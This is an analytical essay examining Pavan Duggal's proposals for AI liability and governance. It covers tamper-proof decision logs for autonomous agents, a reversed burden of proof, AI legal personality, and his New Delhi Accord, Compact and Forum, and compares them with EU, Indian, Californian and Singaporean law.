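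The framework is most detailed on records. Every system at level 3 or above would need what Duggal calls an Agentic AI Black Box Recorder, a tamper-proof log of the whole chain of decisions that courts would accept as primary evidence. The published account calls the log "cryptographic" without describing its design. A common method stores with each entry a short code calculated from that entry and the previous code, so if someone later alters an entry, the codes after it no longer match. This exposes a change only if someone outside the company holds a copy of the codes, because otherwise the company could recalculate them all.

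Companies would keep these logs for between 24 and 84 months. India's 2022 cybersecurity directions already require them to keep logs of computer systems for 180 days, a rule Duggal praises as potentially "game-changing" in ITU's profile of him. His own periods are about four to fourteen times as long. The shortest may still be too short, because Indian law usually allows three years to sue over a broken contract, and a company could lawfully delete the log a year before that time ran out.

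A log may also not show whom to sue. Srinivasan (2026) points out that tools can already trace agents' actions across different companies' systems, but they cannot link a harmful action to the responsible developer unless each agent has a reliable identity. The published account of Duggal's recorder does not mention such identities.

The reversed burden of proof comes from another document, the New Delhi Compact, which Duggal unveiled at the May forum. Normally the person who sues has to prove the case. The Compact would require states to reverse this for harm caused by AI, presumably so that the developer or deployer must disprove its responsibility. The argument for this is strong where the company holds all the evidence, but weaker against a small business that rents a foreign model and may know no more about how it works than the victim does. The published summary does not specify whether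 the reversal covers carelessness, causation or both.

### An illustration: the purchasing agent

In this invented example, a furniture maker in Pune lets an AI agent buy its steel. The agent misreads a price list and commits the company to pay ₹10 crore (100 million rupees) for steel worth ₹7 crore on the open market. The supplier refuses to cancel the order, so someone has to bear the ₹3 crore loss.

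Under present Indian law, the furniture maker is probably responsible. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) says autonomous agents must be tested against traditional principles of authority and attribution, so the company could argue that its agent had no authority to make such a deal. But section 11 of the IT Act treats a message as the sender's if it came from a system programmed "by or on behalf of" the sender to operate automatically. One side's mistake does not normally undo a contract either, although a court might hesitate to enforce it if the supplier knew about the error.

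The company could then seek compensation from the agent's developer. Software licences often cap the developer's liability, and if this one sets the cap at a year's fee of ₹20 lakh (2 million rupees), the company would still lose ₹2.8 crore. The Consumer Protection Act would not help, because its product liability rules exclude commercial loss.

Duggal's framework would probably leave the supplier in the same position, since the company could not blame the algorithm. It would change the dispute between the company and the developer. If the agent was at level 3 or above, a log should show where the wrong price came from. If the log shows that the software misread an ordinary file, the reversed burden of proof would require the developer to disprove its responsibility or pay. If it shows instead that the company had switched off human approval for large orders, the central rule points to the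 company as responsible for its own loss, because it granted the autonomy. The published accounts do not settle whether the licence's cap, which makes a difference of ₹2.8 crore in this case, would still apply.

Suppose the agent is a legal person and signs the contract in its own name. The supplier can sue only the agent. If the agent has no money, the supplier keeps its steel but loses the ₹3 crore it expected to gain. If the law required the agent to carry ₹1 crore of insurance, the supplier would still be ₹2 crore short, while the developer and the furniture maker would pay nothing. If the agent instead signs on the furniture maker's behalf, as a human buyer would, the contract binds the furniture maker much as it does today. Legal personality would then mainly give the furniture maker the right to sue its own software.

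### Does personality fit his own rule?

Making an AI system liable is compatible with making those who grant it autonomy answer for it only if the system's liability doesn't shield them. A law could make the AI system pay first, out of a compulsory fund, and make the developer and deployer cover the rest. The five tiers may be meant to work that way. But if those companies must always cover the shortfall, the victim could sue them directly, and the fund serves as insurance. If they don't have to, they have an obvious reason to put risky agents into legal shells with little money. Air Canada tried something similar on a small scale when it argued, in effect, that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

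Company law is a possible model for AI personhood, but it also shows the risks. Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and make the people behind a company pay its debts, usually when they have abused its separate legal status. Kanojia (2026) would draw on that doctrine and on directors' duties to deal with AI agents, rather than make the agents legal persons.

Other lawyers also propose ways to assign responsibility without giving AI legal personality. According to the law firm Jones Walker, Gervais and Nay would let a court treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, then attribute it to a person or company. In their words, "The AI is the means of attribution, not its target." The court would weigh five factors, including the gap between what a human directed and what the system did. This addresses Duggal's complaint that criminal law presupposes a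 guilty mind, without giving the system rights or assets. Clifford Chance's *Who is responsible for agentic AI?* favours insurance, with premiums that depend on how risky a system is and how well its owner governs it.

Singapore has not settled the question either. A working group convened by IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, discussed it between March and May 2026. In its paper, the group rules out holding AI agents themselves accountable, because they are not persons, but leaves open who should bear the loss when an agent departs from its instructions despite safeguards.

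### How much of this is new?

Others linked liability to levels of autonomy before Duggal did. In 2024, *Levels of Autonomy*, by Smakman, Soder and colleagues, proposed a scale for AI agents that drew on the rules for self-driving vehicles. The think tank interface has also published a five-level scale. At its lowest two levels, the agent does narrow tasks under close supervision and the user remains largely liable. As autonomy rises and the user loses control, responsibility moves to the developer.

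The interface scale can give a different result from Duggal's rule. Suppose a hospital buys a highly autonomous agent and lets it run unsupervised. Under the interface scale, responsibility would fall mainly on the developer, which is better placed to prevent harm. Under Duggal's rule, it could fall on the hospital, which chose to let the agent run unsupervised, or on the developer, which made that possible. Both "granted" autonomy in some sense, so the result would have to depend on the order of his five tiers.

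His ban on the "algorithm did it" defence also has a precedent in California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, two months before Duggal released his agentic framework. The law prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault. The new Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must apply from 9 December 2026, contains a milder version of his reversed burden of proof. It lets courts presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or causal link is likely.

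The logging rule is the most distinctive part of his version. The EU's AI Act also requires automatic logs, but mainly for systems whose use it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or assessing credit. Companies that use those systems must generally keep the logs for at least six months. Duggal would base the duty on a system's autonomy and require logs to be kept for years. An agent that buys steel would probably fall outside the European duty, but it would need a log under his framework if it reached level 3.

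## What international rules does he propose, and what standing do they have?

Duggal wants a treaty on AI, the International AI Accountability Convention, by 2030, Ranjan reports in *Exclusive Chat with Dr. Pavan Duggal on Building Accountable AI Ecosystems*. In the meantime, Duggal has launched several documents of his own, with titles such as Accord, Charter and Compact. The published accounts do not name any state that has signed or joined these documents, so for now they are proposals.

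### From cybercrime to AI

Duggal first called for a treaty, an International Convention on Cyberlaw & Cybersecurity, in May 2015 at an annual UN forum on the information society in Geneva. The ITU published his speech in its *High-Level Policy Statements*. The convention would contain only minimum principles that countries already accept, and each country would build them into its own law. He asked the ITU to set up a working group to decide what the convention should cover.

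Governments disagree deeply about online speech and surveillance, so a short list of agreed principles is easier for them to sign than a detailed code. Their disagreement also means that such a list would change little.

Duggal told the forum that a workshop there had unanimously backed the idea. ITU's *Cyberlaw* lists five speakers for that workshop, including Duggal and an official from India's telecoms department. There is better evidence of support from the Indian government, which told a UN review the same year that it favoured a convention on cybercrime cooperation, according to the Internet Democracy Project's *Addressing India's global cybersecurity concerns* (2015).

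The 2015 speech mentioned robotics, drones and 3-D printing but not AI. Two years later Duggal was still citing cyberattacks such as the WannaCry ransomware to make his case, and he complained that countries concentrated too much on national rules, according to Digital Watch's *Cyberlaw, cyber security law, internet of things and emerging global trends* (2017).

His first treaty proposals on AI concerned criminal law. In 2022, while a UN committee was negotiating a cybercrime treaty, he sent it suggestions on the letterhead of his International Conference on Cyberlaw, Cybercrime & Cybersecurity (2022). He wanted the treaty to criminalise the misuse of AI and to make coders criminally liable if they write AI for illegal purposes. He also wanted states to punish some unintentional misuse, which could make an engineer's honest mistake a crime. The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention against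 Cybercrime in December 2024. Its offences generally require intent, and none applies specifically to people who program AI.

### Algorithmic colonialism

By 2026 Duggal's main complaint was inequality between countries. In *The End of Algorithmic Colonialism* (2026), an article for the trade outlet Digital Terminal, he defines algorithmic colonialism as "the export of governance-free AI into developing markets". He describes a model that one company trains in one country, hosts in a second and sells from a third to someone in a fourth. If it harms that person, he argues, any remedy is theoretical. His examples are people in Lagos, Manila, Dhaka or Delhi whom an imported system wrongly refuses credit or matches to a criminal suspect, and patients there whom it misclassifies.

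These harms are plausible, but the article gives no actual case of one. Not all such harm comes from abroad, since the system that failed the Hyderabad widow Pattanaik describes belonged to her own government.

Duggal proposes a principle he calls Sovereign AI Accountability, under which each state has both the power and the responsibility to regulate AI used within its borders, wherever the developer or deployer is based. The responsibility is the more demanding part, because it puts part of the blame on governments that leave AI unregulated, including India's.

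Duggal finds existing rules inadequate. He writes that the EU's AI Act protects Europeans, American state laws protect Americans, and China's rules operate within China's own constitutional order. That is true, but domestic laws normally work this way, and under his own principle Bangladesh would be responsible for protecting someone in Dhaka. He also objects that the OECD and UNESCO principles and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul AI summits have no means of enforcement against private companies that work across borders. He is right about this, since none of those texts is binding.

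Duggal is more respectful of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, but faults it for doing nothing for the citizen of Lagos or Delhi. Countries outside Europe can join the treaty, however, and any convention Duggal drafts would also protect people only through the states that join it. A more serious weakness, which his article doesn't mention, is that the treaty lets each member decide how far to apply its obligations directly to private companies.

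### Whose law applies?

Duggal's argument assumes that AI systems, even when used abroad, are currently governed by the law of the place where their developers reside. As a description of the law, this is wrong. The EU's AI Act applies to foreign companies that put AI systems on the European market, and to some whose systems produce output for use in the EU. Section 75 of India's IT Act covers offences and contraventions that anyone commits abroad, if they involve a computer in India. The DPDP Act also applies to foreign companies that process personal data to offer goods or services to people in India.

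He accepted much of this in his 2022 submission. He wrote that national criminal laws typically apply once online activity affects computers inside the country, and he asked the negotiators to take account of national laws that apply abroad.

Section 75 extends only the offences and contraventions already in the IT Act to conduct outside India, so it covers a foreign hacker who breaks into a bank in Mumbai. A foreign company whose scoring model wrongly rejects a borrower there has probably committed no offence under the Act, so section 75 would not apply. Parliament could fill that gap without a treaty.

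Enforcement is the harder problem, and his complaint about it has merit. An Indian judgment has little effect on a company with no office, staff or money in India unless a foreign court agrees to enforce it. The EU has leverage over foreign companies because few want to lose access to its market. India has some leverage for the same reason, but The Gambia has hardly any.

Others at Duggal's events have suggested more physical forms of control. Ajay Kumar Arora, a retired air marshal, argued that data centres on Indian soil give the state more control over Indian data than applications run by American or Chinese companies, according to Governance Now's *Agentic AI* (2026). Prasanto Roy, a technology policy adviser, wants India to build its own AI for critical sectors but conceded that the country lacks the capacity to make the necessary hardware, The Week (2026) reported.

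### The New Delhi Accord

The New Delhi Accord on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Tech Law and Governance came out of Duggal's July 2025 summit, where he also presented his ten principles. He led the drafting. According to Digital Terminal, the Accord gathered the main recommendations that speakers made during the one-day event. Cyberlaw Books' *Dr. Pavan Duggal's Role as Chair and Convenor* describes the process as "modelled on multilateral treaty negotiations", but in such negotiations, delegates bargain over the wording on instructions from their governments.

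The organisers report that they sent a consensus statement, apparently the Accord, to the UN, the G20 and the OECD. Cyberlaw Books' *Outcomes and Legacy* mentions no reply from any of them, though it does mention working groups on AI liability, quantum technology and digital rights. These accounts do not reproduce the Accord's text or describe a Global AI Governance Council or any other permanent body to carry it out.

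A second summit in June 2026 included a session on the Accord's progress, with one listed speaker. Participants adopted another text, the GSAIET 2026 Outcome Document, and continued work on model laws, according to Digital Terminal's *GSAIET 2026 Brings Together Global Leaders to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). The article does not name any country that had acted on the Accord. The Week covered the summit as a call for an Indian AI law and did not mention the Accord.

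### The Forum's three documents

The International AI Accountability Forum (IAAF) is the most ambitious of his projects. According to Digital Terminal's advance notice, *International AI Accountability Forum 2026 Set to Shape Global Discourse on AI*, the forum would meet on 14 May 2026 from 9 am to 12.45 pm and produce a set of New Delhi Principles. At the meeting, Duggal unveiled three documents, and the principles had apparently become the first part of one of them, the New Delhi Compact.

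The IAAF Charter would make the Forum a permanent institution in New Delhi that only a unanimous vote of its members could dissolve. The Forum would have nine kinds of bodies, including a Conference of Parties, a secretariat, a tribunal and an authority to certify AI systems or companies. Countries of the Global South would hold 12 of the 21 seats on the Governing Council. A "Founder's Clause" names Duggal as founder, founding chairman and chief architect.

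The New Delhi Compact on AI Accountability has 42 paragraphs in four parts. The first part sets out twelve principles, and the second lists thirteen duties for states. Each state would have to set up a national AI accountability authority, require impact assessments and, as the previous section described, reverse the burden of proof. The third part covers the Forum, an index that would rank countries, and a path to a binding convention. The last part gives countries different timetables according to their capacity. The compact is presumably not binding, since it provides for a later binding convention, although Digital Terminal's account calls the duties "mandatory".

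Duggal's Universal Declaration of AI Accountability Rights has thirty articles, the same number as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. It combines familiar rights, such as equality and a remedy for harm, with newer ones, including mental privacy, fair compensation for data and protection against algorithmic colonialism. Neither declaration is a treaty. The UN General Assembly voted for the 1948 declaration, and governments later turned much of it into binding covenants, but Duggal's has had no comparable vote.

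Digital Terminal calls the IAAF the "first permanent multilateral institution" devoted to AI's legal architecture. "Multilateral" normally means that several states have agreed to something, but the published account names only individuals as attendees. Some of the plan could still work without states. Private bodies already certify companies and rank countries, and the Forum could do both if people trusted its methods. It would then need conflict-of-interest rules, because Duggal's law firm helped organise the Forum and might also advise companies seeking certification. The account mentions no such rules.

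### The Global South Legal Architecture

Later in May, Duggal convened an online meeting that adopted the Global South Legal Architecture for Artificial Intelligence Governance and Accountability. Under its three layers, each country would pass an AI statute, write policies for sectors such as health and finance, and keep a set of standards that it could update without returning to its legislature. Digital Terminal's *Global South AI Law and Governance Dialogue 2026 Establishes Structured Legal Framework* (2026) also lists seven "non-negotiable" pillars, including algorithmic sovereignty and the protection of indigenous data.

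One pillar would ban the scraping and commercial use of personal and cultural data without consent. That is far stricter than India's DPDP Act, which exempts personal data that people have made public. Another would place liability for AI agents on whoever has the main benefit and control, though these may lie with different companies. A third would reverse the burden of proof for foreign AI providers. If it applied only to them, someone harmed by an Indian company's system would have a harder case to prove than someone harmed by an identical American one.

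The planned model law is the most practical item because a legislature can copy it without joining anything. India's Parliament, for example, based the IT Act partly on a model law on electronic commerce from UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission. But governments had negotiated that text, which gave other countries a reason to trust it.

The second planned product is a mutual legal assistance compact, under which countries would share information, recognise each other's audits and coordinate enforcement against foreign AI companies. Shared audits could help a small regulator that cannot afford to examine a large model itself. The compact would be less useful for making a company in California hand over evidence or pay damages, because the United States would not be a member. In 2022 Duggal dismissed existing mutual assistance treaties as ineffective, partly because each country decides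 whether to cooperate, so a new compact would need stronger duties to cooperate.

### Deadlines and signatures

Several of the promised dates have already passed. The last column below reflects public sources as of early December 2026.

| Promise | Date set | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the IAAF's advisory board | Weeks after 14 May 2026 | No list in public view |
| Drafting committee for the model law | Within 30 days of adoption | No membership in public view |
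| Consultation on the index's method | During 2026 | A few weeks left |
| Model law | About nine months after adoption | Due in early 2027 |
| Assistance compact open for signature | Within twelve months | Due in spring 2027 |
| First Conference of Parties and first index | 14 May 2027 | Not yet due |

The advisory board was to include former heads of state, Nobel laureates and retired supreme court judges. The full texts of the Charter, Compact and Declaration do not seem to be public. Duggal held his annual conference in New Delhi from 25 to 27 November, and Governance Now's report on it mentions neither the Forum nor any new member. A single news report may have left these out, but the Forum would have had good reason to announce it if a government had joined.

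A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. A head of government or foreign minister can express that consent, but most other officials need specific authority. Manoj Kumar, an additional secretary in India's law ministry, spoke at both May events, and an official of Uganda's technology ministry and a member of the European Parliament each took part in one of them. Their participation did not commit any of those institutions. Rajiv Mani, the law ministry official who recommended minimal regulation in 2025, urged binding frameworks at the June 2026 summit, according to Digital Terminal, but his speech did not make the Indian government a party to the Accord.

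The New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 is a separate document that governments did endorse. It came from the AI Impact Summit, which India hosted. An early count in The National (2026) listed 86 countries and two international organisations, the figure Duggal uses. The final list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 90 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, plus the EU and the UN's agricultural development fund.

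The Declaration won wide support by keeping its content weak. The text repeatedly describes its initiatives as voluntary, and according to NDTV, officials said they wanted to encourage cooperation without imposing regulation. Fortune (2026) judged the summit "thinner on binding commitments" than on investment. Duggal fairly cites the endorsements as proof that India can bring governments together. But the Declaration has the same defect he finds in the Bletchley and Seoul texts, since nobody can enforce it against a company.

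The instruments have similar names and are easy to confuse. Digital Terminal's account of the Legal Architecture lists the Declaration alongside Duggal's Accord and Compact as instruments "already adopted by the Global South", which could easily lead readers to conclude, mistakenly, that 90 governments had backed all three.

Duggal also hopes to contribute his documents to the UN's work on AI, which includes a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in which governments take part. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) treated the Dialogue as the test of whether the February summit's principles would become enforceable standards. Sending a document to a UN process does not give it official status, though a government could take up an idea from it.

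### Superintelligence and rights against AI

In September 2026 Duggal warned that the next two or three years would be crucial. He thought artificial general intelligence might arrive by the end of 2026 or early 2027, and superintelligence a few years later. He also thought superintelligence could exceed the intelligence of all humanity. Chundawat reports that Duggal relied on remarks by Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who both run AI companies. Their opinions are relevant, but Duggal offered no other evidence for his dates.

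His legal proposals suit this danger less well than they suit a faulty credit model. Liability and logs are mostly useful after harm has occurred, when a court can still identify a company and make it pay. If a system could outwit everyone, the law would have to apply before anyone built or released it. The Duggal Doctrine includes proposals for safety boards and advance notice of general intelligence, but in September he reportedly called for stronger security measures without proposing a limit on building such systems.

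He also said it was time to recognise that humans have rights against AI. Since AI systems have no legal duties at present, such rights would in practice be claims against companies and governments. Privacy and equality laws already provide some of them. Countries can establish the less familiar ones without an international declaration, as Chile did in 2021 when it amended its constitution to protect brain activity and information drawn from it.

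Duggal claimed that no country has a law specifically on agentic AI, and noted that Singapore's guidelines are voluntary. His claim is plausible if he means a statute devoted to agents. But the EU's AI Act defines AI systems partly by their autonomy, so it can cover agents without naming them, and California already bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomous conduct. An Indian statute on agents might be the first of its kind, but its drafters could draw on foreign rules.
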